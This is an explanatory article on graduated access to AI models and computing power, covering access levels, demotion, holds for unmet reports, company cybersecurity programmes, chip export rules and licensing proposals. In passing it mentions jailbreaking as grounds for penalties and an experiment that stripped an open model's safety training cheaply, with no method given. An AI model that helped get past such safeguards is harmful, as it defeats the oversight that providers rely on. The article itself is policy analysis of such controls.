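# Graduated access to AI models and computing power based on audit records and unmet obligations

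## What does it mean to make access depend on a user's record?

Graduated access is a way of controlling who can use powerful artificial intelligence. A provider (an AI developer, a cloud company, a chip seller or a government) gives a user stronger AI models or more computing power in steps. Each step depends on the user's record, which includes audit findings, past incidents, and any reports, repairs or payments the user still owes. The user may be a person, a company or a country. Public funders treat some cash advances and grants similarly, withholding the next payment until the recipient has accounted for the last one.

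A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who patch those flaws and to people who use them to break in, and a provider often can't tell from a single request which of the two it is serving. Refusing everyone carries risks too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for sharing AI with cybersecurity teams, warns of an "offensive overhang", in which organisations grow more vulnerable because attackers have tools that defenders lack. A user's record gives the provider evidence beyond the request and the user's stated intentions.

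By late 2026 several companies and governments were running parts of such a scheme. None in public view was running all of it.

### Levels, evidence, demotion and the hold

A complete scheme has four parts: a set of access levels, a rule for what evidence moves a user up, a list of events that move a user down (demotion), and a rule that blocks any further access while the user has an unmet obligation (a hold).

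An access level is a set of capabilities and the conditions for having them. *Asymmetry by Design* lists things a developer can vary besides the model itself, such as how many requests a user may send, how much computing time the model may spend on an answer, which outside tools it can connect to, and whether the user may fine-tune it (train it further on new data). A provider could use these to build four or five levels from a single model. The framework's general rule is that the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to get it, with the highest-risk capabilities closed to all but a select few.

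Most existing proposals stop short of graduated access in what they count as evidence for moving up. *Asymmetry by Design* would have developers check an organisation's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of named staff, and perhaps repeat the checks at intervals. It would also let a defender ask for an extra capability for a specific, justified purpose. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the applicant's characteristics. A graduated scheme adds evidence about what the applicant did at the level below. A new firm with excellent credentials could therefore start near the top of a scheme that sorts by credentials, but would have to start near the bottom of one that sorts by record.

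Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, set out a more formal version with three tiers: open systems for learning, more capable ones for research and development, and frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available) for vetted organisations only. They score an AI system on capability *C*, autonomy *A*, the consequences of its domain *D*, and usage and safety *S*, and put it in the highest tier that any score indicates:

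T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Every term in the formula describes the AI system. The scheme includes incident history under *S*, but only the system's. Tier 3 admits only vetted organisations, yet the formula has no term for an organisation's past behaviour.

Demotion already exists in a crude form. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends penalties for users who try to evade monitoring, for instance by jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) or by letting unauthorised people into a registered account, and notes that some developers ban users who break their policies. A ban removes all of a user's access at once, so a provider with no other sanction has a reason to overlook small breaches, because banning the user would be disproportionate and would lose the provider a customer. Intermediate access levels let the provider respond to small breaches with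 less risk of losing the customer.

The hold gets the least attention in writing about AI. Toh and Jain describe a hold on a model, in which a system gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or is placed provisionally in a stricter tier, until its developer demonstrates that it is safe. The closest thing to a hold on a user is in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work, where the company can suspend an individual's access over inadequate account security while that person remains identity-verified.

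### What a user did and what a user still owes

There are good reasons to keep the hold separate from the rest of the record, rather than count a missing report as one more mark against the user.

Audit history consists of the findings of past audits and inspections, with any recorded incidents and violations. Later good conduct can outweigh a bad entry but can't undo it. An outstanding obligation (a report, a repair, an investment, a payment) ends on the day the user delivers. Weighing a history takes judgement about how serious a breach was, how long ago it happened, and whether it helps predict the user's conduct next year. Applying a hold for an unmet obligation takes hardly any judgement, because it depends only on whether the user has delivered what was due, such as a report.

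A user can have a good audit record but unmet obligations, or a poor record and no unmet obligations. A laboratory that passes every inspection but forgets to send in its annual usage report faces a hold despite its clean history. Another laboratory leaked a password two years ago, accepted a demotion, fixed the fault and reported everything. It has no unmet obligations, so no hold applies, but the provider may still think it is too early for a promotion.

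A minimal version of the rule makes the separation exact. Let *H* be a user's audit history and *O* the number of obligations the user has outstanding. A user at level *n* moves to level *n* + 1 only if *H* meets the standard for *n* + 1 and *O* = 0. The user drops to level *n* − 1 if *H* falls below the standard for level *n*, whatever the value of *O*. Outstanding obligations therefore prevent a user from moving up but do not by themselves move the user down.

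If the provider merged a user's record and unmet obligations into a single score, a long clean history could outweigh a missing report, and a well-regarded user could stop reporting. The history is itself partly built from reports, so a user that files no incident reports appears to have had no incidents. Putting access on hold until a missing report arrives keeps that evidence coming in. The hold needs a time limit, and the scheme should fix in advance the date after which a withheld report is treated as a violation in its own right instead of as merely late.

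### Staged release is a different thing

Writers on AI use "staged", "phased", "tiered" and "graduated" almost interchangeably for two largely unrelated practices.

In a staged release, a developer releases a model to everyone in phases. OpenAI set the pattern in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the smallest of four versions in February, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, the company looked for misuse and gave researchers time to prepare. Anyone could use each new version without having to show what they had done with the previous one.

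OpenAI followed the same pattern in 2026. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June that a small group of trusted partners would get the new models first, at the US government's request. The public got them on 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* attributes this second phase to further government testing of the model and more meetings with the company. The first users did not have to pass any tests themselves.

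Staged release and graduated access differ in how they treat an inactive user. After a year of doing nothing, the user would have the full model under a staged release, like everyone else, but would still be at its starting level under graduated access, while others had moved up.

Some publications confuse tiered access with staged release. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) quotes an interviewee who recommends "a tiered or staged access approach" and means publishing the research papers first, then a hosted interface, then the model's files. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, discusses staged releases and tiered access as one continuous development from GPT-2 to Anthropic's Mythos model. Toh and Jain are among the few who distinguish the two, stating that their tiers are "not a graduated release model".

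Staged release and graduated access partly overlap. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes releases that begin with a small, selected group and widen from there. If the provider chose that first group by past conduct, the release would work like graduated access until the model became available to everyone. But evidence about one practice doesn't carry over to the other. OpenAI found minimal misuse of GPT-2 between stages, which is evidence about how dangerous the model was, not about whether people behave better when their next level of access depends on their conduct.

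### Who carries the record

Rules of this kind can fall on three sorts of user, and an auditor would look for something different in each.

The most familiar users are the individuals and firms that use a model. The auditor compares their actual use with the use they declared. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers monitor the volume and timing of requests, login patterns and, for riskier models, the content of inputs and outputs. An auditor would most want to see this content, but security firms will resist handing it over because it can contain client data and details of their defences.

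Developers and data centres that buy compute (the chips and computing time needed to train and run models) would be accountable for what they build with it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows the know-your-customer check from banking, where banks verify a client's identity and intentions. Buyers would prove their identity, document their planned AI projects and confirm that they comply with safety rules. Cloud companies would log each customer's usage and refuse unverified customers any compute above a set threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that the US government ensure providers run such checks, partly to close loopholes in export controls. These checks mostly determine who gets access. To make access graduated, the cloud company would also have to raise or lower a buyer's limit based on how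 the buyer used earlier compute, such as whether its training run matched the one it had declared.

States that import chips are the third kind of user, and American chip exports to the Gulf are the obvious example. An auditor would check whether the chips are where the importer said they would be, who operates them, and whether any have gone to a buyer that the exporting government has barred. The unmet obligation might be a promised investment or a security upgrade. But a state has to answer for companies it might not run, so one firm's diverted shipment could delay access for the whole country.

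### Taking access back

A provider can demote a user only if it can withdraw the access it gave, which depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users send requests to it over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building and that the owner can cancel. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer after the US government ordered it to suspend use by foreign nationals (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). The decision didn't depend on any customer's record, so it wasn't a demotion, but it showed that a provider can withdraw access to a hosted model.

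Anyone can download and run the files, called weights, of an open-weight model. The developer can't revoke access afterward because the user has a complete copy. The user can also pass that copy on and remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of one large open model for under $200 of compute. Restricting who may download the weights helps only a little, because the developer can't fully monitor whether approved users share them (Solaiman 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

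Computing power divides along similar lines. A cloud company can cut off rented computing time immediately. A seller whose chips are already in a foreign data centre can take back much less, and its leverage over the buyer comes mainly from being able to withhold the next shipment.

### One firm's year: an illustration

The firm, the provider's rules and the dates in this example are invented. Kestrel Lane is a forty-person company that breaks into clients' computer systems, with their permission, to find weak points. It wants to use a hosted model with three access levels. Level 1 is the ordinary model with its ordinary refusals. At level 2, the model will write working attack code for systems the firm has permission to test. Level 3 adds AI agents that can run such tests for days without supervision. Users at every level must report any security incident within ten days of discovering it.

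In January the provider checks Kestrel Lane's registration, owners and stated purpose, and admits it at level 1. The firm has a good reputation in the trade, but it starts at the lowest level because it has no record with this provider.

In April an auditor samples 200 sessions from the logs and asks Kestrel Lane for the client's written permission for each one. Kestrel Lane produces all 200, and the provider promotes it to level 2 in May.

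In August someone steals an employee's login and uses it for three hours. The firm spots the intrusion that afternoon, cancels the login and tells the affected client. It does not tell the provider, because the person who files the reports is on leave and nobody else thinks to do it. The provider's monitoring has flagged the strange session, and on the eleventh day the provider places a hold.

Kestrel Lane keeps level 2 and continues its work for existing clients. It can't add staff accounts, raise its usage limit or apply for level 3, although its April audit would have supported an application. If the thief had used the login to attack a hospital, or if the firm had tried to hide the theft, the provider would have moved the firm back to level 1 under its rules.

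Kestrel Lane submits the report at the end of September, with the session logs and proof that every employee now signs in with a hardware key. The provider checks that the report is complete and lifts the hold the same day, restoring the firm's right to expand and to apply. The lateness is recorded in the audit history as a minor violation. When the firm applies for level 3 in December, it has no unmet obligations, and the decision depends on how much weight the provider gives to one late report of a theft that the firm otherwise handled well.

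## How is access to AI models graded?

Kestrel Lane, the fictional security firm, reached level 2 because an auditor had checked 200 of its sessions. By late 2026, no AI developer had published a promotion rule like this. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide access into levels, and OpenAI and Anthropic use levels for cybersecurity work, but these schemes mostly sort applicants by who they are and what they intend to do.

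### The release gradient and structured access

Researchers first treated the degree of access as a decision about the model. Solaiman's 2023 release gradient replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with a range. At one end, the developer keeps the model to itself. Further along, the developer releases the model gradually, lets people use a hosted version, or opens an API (an interface through which other software can send requests). Next, the developer publishes the weights, and at the far end it publishes everything else too. With each step, the developer gives up some control in return for openness. Shevlane's structured access, from 2022, covers the middle of the range, where the developer still runs the model.

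Structured access lets a developer treat two users differently, but it doesn't settle which user should get what. Later proposals try to.

### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Toh and Jain want a public body, such as a national AI safety institute, to decide who may download or use each AI system. Their scheme has three tiers, named after the purposes the systems serve.

Tier 1 is for students, teachers and members of the public who want to learn how AI works, which rarely requires the strongest model. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system anonymously, and developers could publish its weights, because they would deliberately keep its capability low.

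Tier 2 is for exploration, meaning scientific work, engineering, business automation and safety research. Its models are strong but below the frontier, and the conditions for access tighten as they get stronger. A weaker Tier 2 model might have open weights under a licence that restricts its use, while a stronger one might require registration, an identity check and monitoring.

Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier, with uses in defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure. The developer doesn't publish the weights. Vetted organisations use the model through a hosted interface or under a formal access agreement, and the operator keeps logs that link every use to an accountable party.

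The highest of the four scores introduced earlier determines a system's tier. Toh and Jain would measure capability roughly by training compute at first, then by benchmark results, and then by tests of whether the model helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They would give the attack tests the most weight at the border between Tiers 2 and 3. They grade autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start further agents. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. The domain score is higher for work such as biological design or running a power grid. The fourth score combines the developer's declared purpose with the evidence that the system is safe.

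A mathematics tutor for schools is a candidate for Tier 1 because of its declared purpose. If its underlying model is strong enough for Tier 2, the tutor moves to Tier 2, because a harmless purpose can't lower the tier set by its capability. If the developer then lets it work unsupervised for long periods, with authority to message parents and spend school money, its autonomy could move it to Tier 3. This cautious rule stops developers from getting a dangerous system into a lower tier by describing it as educational. It also gives the tutor's developer no credit for low scores on the other axes.

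The second half of the model limits how widely anyone may share a system. Let *X* be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). Toh and Jain require that

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where *B* is the widest permissible access. *B* can't rise when capability, autonomy or the consequences of the domain rise, and it can't fall when the evidence of safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability *C*_max, above which they think nobody should build or deploy a system at all.

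They also derive *B* from the amount of risk a regulator will tolerate:

B(C, A, D, S) = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

Here *R* is the expected harm, *R*_max is the regulator's limit, and *K* is the strength of the controls that remain, such as logging, revoking access and patching. *K* falls as *X* grows, and at *X* = 1 the developer has lost all of those controls. The regulator widens access until the weaker controls raise the expected harm to the limit.

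The mathematics gives a direction but no quantities. Toh and Jain don't estimate *R* or *K*, and their curves are illustrative, so a regulator couldn't use the formula to decide whether 500 firms or 5,000 should have a model that writes attack code. The formula also gives every user of a system the same bound, because *S* includes the system's incident history, not each user's. A laboratory that caused an incident would face the same *B* as one that reported it.

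A graduated version would give each user *i* a separate limit, *X_i*, which also depended on that user's audit history *H_i*:

X_i ≤ B(C, A, D, S, H_i)

Grading access by audit records would require someone to audit users as well as models. There are far more users than models, so the change would be larger in practice than it looks on paper.

### Access that favours defenders

*Asymmetry by Design*, the framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts with who the users are. It describes differential access, which means giving defenders better AI capabilities than attackers can get, or the same capabilities sooner. Depending on the risk of the capability, a developer can promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. Some defenders get access even when the default is denial, because attackers will probably obtain similar capabilities eventually and defenders need to prepare.

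The main question is which defenders to favour. A developer that gives access only to organisations with mature security teams lowers the chance that someone steals or misuses the tool. But a large bank with such a team may need the help less than a town's water utility with one IT employee. The developer could help the utility through a vetted security company, but that would add more people to check.

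*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a form of access review that applies beyond cybersecurity. It would limit dangerous capabilities to vetted user groups and uses, so that fewer people could attempt misuse and fewer would need monitoring. Users get access based on their identity and purpose. Their conduct afterwards matters mainly as grounds for the penalties mentioned earlier, and years of good behavior don't lead to more access.

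### What each level of Daybreak opens

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is the most thoroughly documented scheme in operation. The company's *Cybersecurity Action Plan*, published in April 2026, listed "democratizing cyber defense" first among its five pillars. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI argued for giving advanced models to many trusted defenders under tighter controls, rather than to a small approved group. It planned to include government users at every level and smaller providers of critical infrastructure. For this it used a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of Daybreak.

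On 10 August OpenAI announced two levels of access above ordinary use, Blue and Red. Separate screening software can block a request, or the model itself can refuse it because of its training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes screening that interferes with legitimate defensive work, while Red adds models trained to refuse less.

At the standard level, customers use OpenAI's general models with all the usual safeguards. That is enough for reviewing code, patching it and thinking through how an attacker might approach a system. The Blue level reduces refusals on some of those models for tasks such as analysing malware, sorting vulnerability reports and responding to a break-in. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start at this level. The Red level is for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission),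 developing working exploits and similar research. It gives access to specialised models that aren't available at the other levels.

OpenAI measured the difference with an internal set of requests about advanced techniques, such as chaining several flaws together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, completed 95.0%, and its predecessor completed 57.3%. For this kind of work, almost all of the added capability comes with the move from Blue to Red. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because it consists of the requests Red is meant for.

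The models covered by a level also change as new ones appear. The later version of OpenAI's help page lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models that refuse less under Blue, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. A Blue member can therefore keep the same approval and find that it applies to none of the newest models. Access also depends on the member's employer, since Blue members who work inside a Red-approved organisation get fewer refusals on three intermediate models than Blue members elsewhere.

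GPT-6 Cyber is in effect a further level inside Red, because Red customers need separate approval to use it. OpenAI released it to selected Red customers on 5 November and rated its cybersecurity capability "Critical" under the company's safety framework, one step above GPT-5.6 Cyber's "High" rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. It also reported that OpenAI planned to extend the model to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Under that plan, a Red customer would get GPT-6 Cyber by waiting, regardless of what it had done with GPT-5.6 Cyber, so this part of Daybreak works more like a staged release than graduated access.

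### Getting into Daybreak

An individual can apply only for Blue. The applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and switch on a stricter form of account protection that disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message. The applicant must also own a FIDO2 security key, a small physical device that proves the person signing in has it with them. A passkey on a phone doesn't count. After these steps, OpenAI verifies the applicant's identity and then decides on the application.

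In August the company said it would require hardware keys from 1 September. Its help pages later gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements or lose access. The deadline makes this requirement resemble an outstanding obligation, although users must secure their accounts rather than report on what they did.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate route for organisations. They fill in an intake form and then go through a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a know-your-customer check, which an outside identity company helps to run. OpenAI also makes its own checks and tells the organisation whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and in some products the user has to turn it on as well. Red also requires single sign-on,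 so that staff reach the models through the organisation's central login. To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, an organisation must normally list the network addresses its requests will come from.

These steps don't require an organisation to spend time in Blue before it applies for Red. OpenAI says that it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A reviewer could consider past use of OpenAI's models under "trust", and some probably have. But the company publishes no standard for this, so a Blue member can't know what record would get it into Red. OpenAI also states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access.

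Daybreak allows only a narrow range of uses. Members may test a system they don't own if they have explicit permission, but the onboarding guide restricts Daybreak to internal security work and excludes security services that a firm offers to outsiders. A company like Kestrel Lane, whose business is testing other people's systems, might have to use the separate partner programme for much of its work.

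### What a Daybreak member owes

The contract contains the closest thing to unmet obligations. OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of the application form, includes the terms in English. It still uses the name Trusted Access for Cyber, so the current wording may differ.

A member must tell OpenAI in writing if anything material in its application changes. Failing to do so is a material breach, as is giving false information. The member must also report at once if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used its credentials without authority or for an unapproved purpose. These duties arise only when such events occur. The terms set no date for a regular report and don't require the member to show what it used the models for. OpenAI can still ask, however. Its newer form, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires applicants to be willing to supply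 further information both before and after they get access.

OpenAI may, at its sole discretion, suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or assurances before access continues, or add requirements and limits. These powers already allow it to run a graduated scheme. It could demote a customer by limiting what the customer may do, or delay an expansion of access until a document arrives. But the terms don't commit OpenAI to doing so consistently, so it could treat two customers with the same late document differently without breaking the contract.

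Under the indemnity, if someone uses a member's credentials in breach of the terms and this harms a third party, the member must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities and legal costs. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally agree to such a clause are exempt. Unlike a demotion, this penalty grows with the damage, and it gives a firm a strong reason to guard its logins.

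It may also make a firm slower to report a theft. A firm that tells OpenAI about a stolen login hands over evidence that it may be liable, and it can't predict whether OpenAI will respond with a request for documents or with termination. Failing to report the theft is also a breach, but it is risky only if OpenAI is likely to find out. A published scale of responses, with milder treatment for prompt reports, would reduce the problem with little burden on OpenAI.

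### Losing access and getting it back

Daybreak's suspensions for inadequate account security go further than holds. OpenAI can revoke an individual's approval if the user switches off the required account protection or no longer has a qualifying hardware key. Correcting the fault doesn't automatically restore approval. The user has to verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI may refuse.

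This strictness is defensible because an account that went without protection for a month may have had an intruder in it, and a fresh check gives the company a chance to find out. But a security analyst who loses a key can't say when, or whether, work will resume. Under a hold, the analyst would know exactly what to do to regain access.

OpenAI has also withdrawn access from users who had broken no rules and had no unmet obligations. After correcting a technical error in its verification process, it removed Blue from the people affected, apologised and told them to reapply, without promising that they would get it back. A scheme that relied on records would have to mark such a gap as the provider's mistake, or a later reviewer might read it as a suspension for misconduct.

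### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic began by giving Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would not make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

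The conditions concerned the partners' role and purpose, which were to find and fix flaws in systems that many other people depend on. Partners would share lessons with one another as far as they were able. Only Anthropic had a deadline to report, having promised to publish what it had learned within 90 days. A graduated scheme would also require each partner to report before receiving further access.

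In early June Anthropic added around 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reported that the new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the model was still restricted because neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such cyber capabilities. Anthropic would give priority for the next places to essential infrastructure, critical open-source software and safety testers.

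A company that chooses its customers one by one invites lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months pressing Anthropic for Mythos Preview while the company was still working on a formal programme to decide who would get Mythos 5 and later models with fewer restrictions. A published standard would let rejected applicants see which requirements they had failed to meet, though it wouldn't end the lobbying.

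Anthropic already had a more open route for less powerful models, the Cyber Verification Program. Professionals whose legitimate security work triggered the ordinary safeguards could apply, free of charge, for fewer interruptions on Opus and Sonnet models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* required members to let the company retain their data. An organisation that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of its data could set up a separate workspace with retention switched on.

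This condition matters for any later use of a record, because a provider that stores nothing has little to show an auditor. OpenAI instead lets Daybreak customers arrange for it to retain no data, but a customer that does so on an API project using GPT-6 Cyber generally has to set up an extra form of safety processing.

Anthropic widened the verification programme over the summer. It reviewed applications itself and blocked prohibited uses for every member, according to *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026), a report on one security company that was admitted. *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (ThaiCERT, 2026) described a further expansion in August, which made Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities available through security partners as well as the programme.

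On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as the first models covered. Every tier includes all three, whereas OpenAI keeps its specialised models for Red. Anthropic's tiers therefore most likely differ in how strict the blocking is. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work and don't have to start at the lowest.

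Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members as a group to the tier called Specialized Access. They qualified because they had been members, regardless of what each had done with Mythos Preview, including how much they had used it and how many flaws they had fixed.

The two companies started from different points, but by autumn their arrangements were similar. Both used applications, access levels and reviews by their own staff, though the US government also had a part in approving customers for some models. Neither company had announced that it would move a member to a higher level for a good audit.

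### Higher limits for paying customers

Developers sort ordinary API customers into usage tiers based on their account history. Each tier limits how many requests a customer may send in a given time and how much it may spend. A new customer starts near the bottom, and its limits rise as its total payments grow and, at some developers, as its account gets older.

This payment-based system closely resembles graduated access in form. Every customer starts with limited access, and the requirements for each step up are public. An unpaid bill can work as a hold, because the developer may stop serving the account until the customer pays. The system also costs little to run, since the developer already has the payment records and needs no auditor to interpret them.

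But the record covers only whether a customer paid, and for how long. A criminal group with money can pay on time for months, while a small university laboratory with a clean safety record stays at a low limit because it spends little. The reward also differs, because a higher usage tier mainly lets a customer send more requests, which isn't equivalent to getting access to GPT-6 Cyber.

The tiers may still deter some misuse. Low limits slow down anyone who wants to run a large operation from a new account, and if a developer bans a user with an old account, any replacement account starts at the lowest tier. This gives users a reason to protect established accounts, but it also gives others a reason to steal or buy them.

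Of the schemes compared below, only the payment tiers have a published rule that gives a user more access for a good record. In the others, a user's conduct may be a reason to withdraw access, or a reviewer may consider it privately.

| Scheme | Identity | Purpose | Security | Audit history | Outstanding obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (proposal) | Upper Tier 2 and Tier 3 | Yes | Safeguards in Tier 3 | The AI system's, not the user's | Missing safety evidence narrows access to the system |
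| *Asymmetry by Design* (proposal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monitoring, but no promotion rule | No |
| Google DeepMind's access review (proposal) | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Violations bring penalties | No |
| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Yes | Yes | Hardware key and account protection | No published promotion rule | Lapsed security can end access; a new application follows |
| Daybreak Red, for organisations | Business check | Yes | Single sign-on; listed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber through the API | No published promotion rule | OpenAI may demand documents before access continues |
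| Project Glasswing | Selected organisations | Yes | Anthropic's own criteria | No announced rule | Sharing of lessons, with no deadline |
| Cyber Verification Program | By application | Yes | No announced rule | Data retention in the earlier version; no announced promotion rule | No announced rule |
| Ordinary usage tiers | Account and payment details | No | No | Payments and account age only | Unpaid bills |

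## How is access to chips and computing time graded?

Governments have more control over chips than over models. American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, so the US Commerce Department can decide which foreign buyers get them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the conditions repeatedly since 2022. In January 2025 BIS published rules that contained most parts of a graduated scheme, but it never enforced them and repealed them in November 2026. Researchers have also proposed ways to attach conditions to rented computing time and to chips that buyers already own.

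### Checks on customers who rent compute

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the government set a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer runs and require an identity check on anyone about to cross it. When the paper was published, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim suggest an initial threshold of roughly the number of calculations used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time.

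Cloud companies could apply this threshold using their billing records, because they charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into calculations. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) and runs them at 40% of their top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ calculations

That is close to outside estimates for GPT-4. The company can work this out without seeing the customer's code or data. It would track each customer's running total and begin the identity check before the total reached the threshold.

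The check would cover the customer's registration, its directors, the people who own or control it, and the general purpose of the work. Afterwards the cloud company would look for changes, such as a contract that grows beyond what the stated project needs, or a customer that seems to be training a new model on chips it rented to run a finished one. The company would report customers who matched a high-risk profile. A request for far more compute than today's leading models need could be enough to count as high risk.

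Egan and Heim's proposal has one threshold and no rule for promoting customers to higher levels of access, but it would produce much of the evidence such a rule needs. Cloud companies would record each decision to grant or deny compute above the threshold. If the government made safety and cybersecurity standards compulsory, the companies could also confirm that a customer met them before granting access.

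A cloud company's records would be better evidence of how much compute a customer used than of what the customer did with it. Training a model and serving it to the public can both occupy thousands of chips, and some cloud services hide a customer's work from the cloud company. The number of chips and how they are networked give some indication of which the customer is doing. A customer could also split a project among several companies to stay below the threshold at each one, so a clean record with one company is weak evidence about the customer's total use. US competition law may restrict how much the companies can tell one another.

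### Chips that need a renewable licence

James Petrie's 2024 design for "offline licensing" would let a regulator keep some control over chips after delivery. The chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls how it starts and runs) would check for a current licence cryptographically signed by the regulator. When the licence expired, the firmware would disable the chip until the owner loaded a new licence, which could be done without connecting the chip to the internet.

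Petrie judged that Nvidia's H100 probably already had the security features needed for licensing, so the manufacturer could add it through a firmware update. An owner with the right equipment might still bypass the licensing by tampering with the hardware, but doing that reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive.

The regulator could make each renewal depend on the user's record. It might ask for a usage report, an inspection, or proof that the chips are still in the declared building. Users with good audit histories could get one-year licences, while new users might have to renew every month.

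However, refusing a renewal is much harsher than a hold, because an expired licence shuts down chips that a hospital or laboratory may be relying on. The regulator could reduce this risk by giving an organisation that reports late short renewals for the chips it already has while refusing licences for new ones. The chips would also be harder to sell, because a foreign government could switch off buyers' data centres for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

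### The Data Center Validated End User rules

BIS's clearest track-record test is in its programme for foreign data centres. BIS already allowed trusted companies in China and India, called validated end users, to receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended this treatment to data centres in other countries from 2 October 2024. The BIS press release *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) presents the programme as an exchange in which operators accept US security requirements for faster, more predictable access to chips.

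An operator applied to a committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The operator had to list its current and potential customers, disclose dealings with organisations on US sanctions lists, and describe its security. Its own government had to give assurances about how the technology would be used. The committee considered evidence about past conduct, including the operator's compliance with US export controls and its "record of exclusive engagement in appropriate end-use activities". The committee could ask for an inspection before approval, and the operator had to agree to on-site reviews afterwards.

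Approved operators also had to report to BIS every 15 January and 15 July. Each report had to include an inventory of the chips they had received, the delivery dates, a description of how they were using the compute, and a list of customers and what each one was doing. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an operator's status, in whole or in part.

These rules covered audit history, outstanding obligations and demotion, but they had no automatic hold that made the next shipment depend on the last report. BIS could have suspended an operator for a late report, but it didn't commit to doing so, and the operator couldn't know in advance how long a delay would lead to suspension.

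In January 2025 BIS added detailed guidelines in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. An independent assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met US federal security standards. Operators had to account for their chips twice a year, including lost, broken and resold ones, and tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement. The possible penalties included loss of status and "denial of chip allocations or export licenses". Such a denial could have worked as a hold if BIS had specified how an operator could end it.

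The guidelines also loosened the track-record test. An applicant needed "a credible plan to meet or demonstrated track record of meeting" the security standards, so a company that had a convincing plan but had never opened a data centre could qualify for the same status as one that had run secure data centres for ten years. Accepting a plan is reasonable because a company can't build a record with advanced chips until someone sells it some. A graduated scheme would deal with this by starting the newcomer on a small number of chips.

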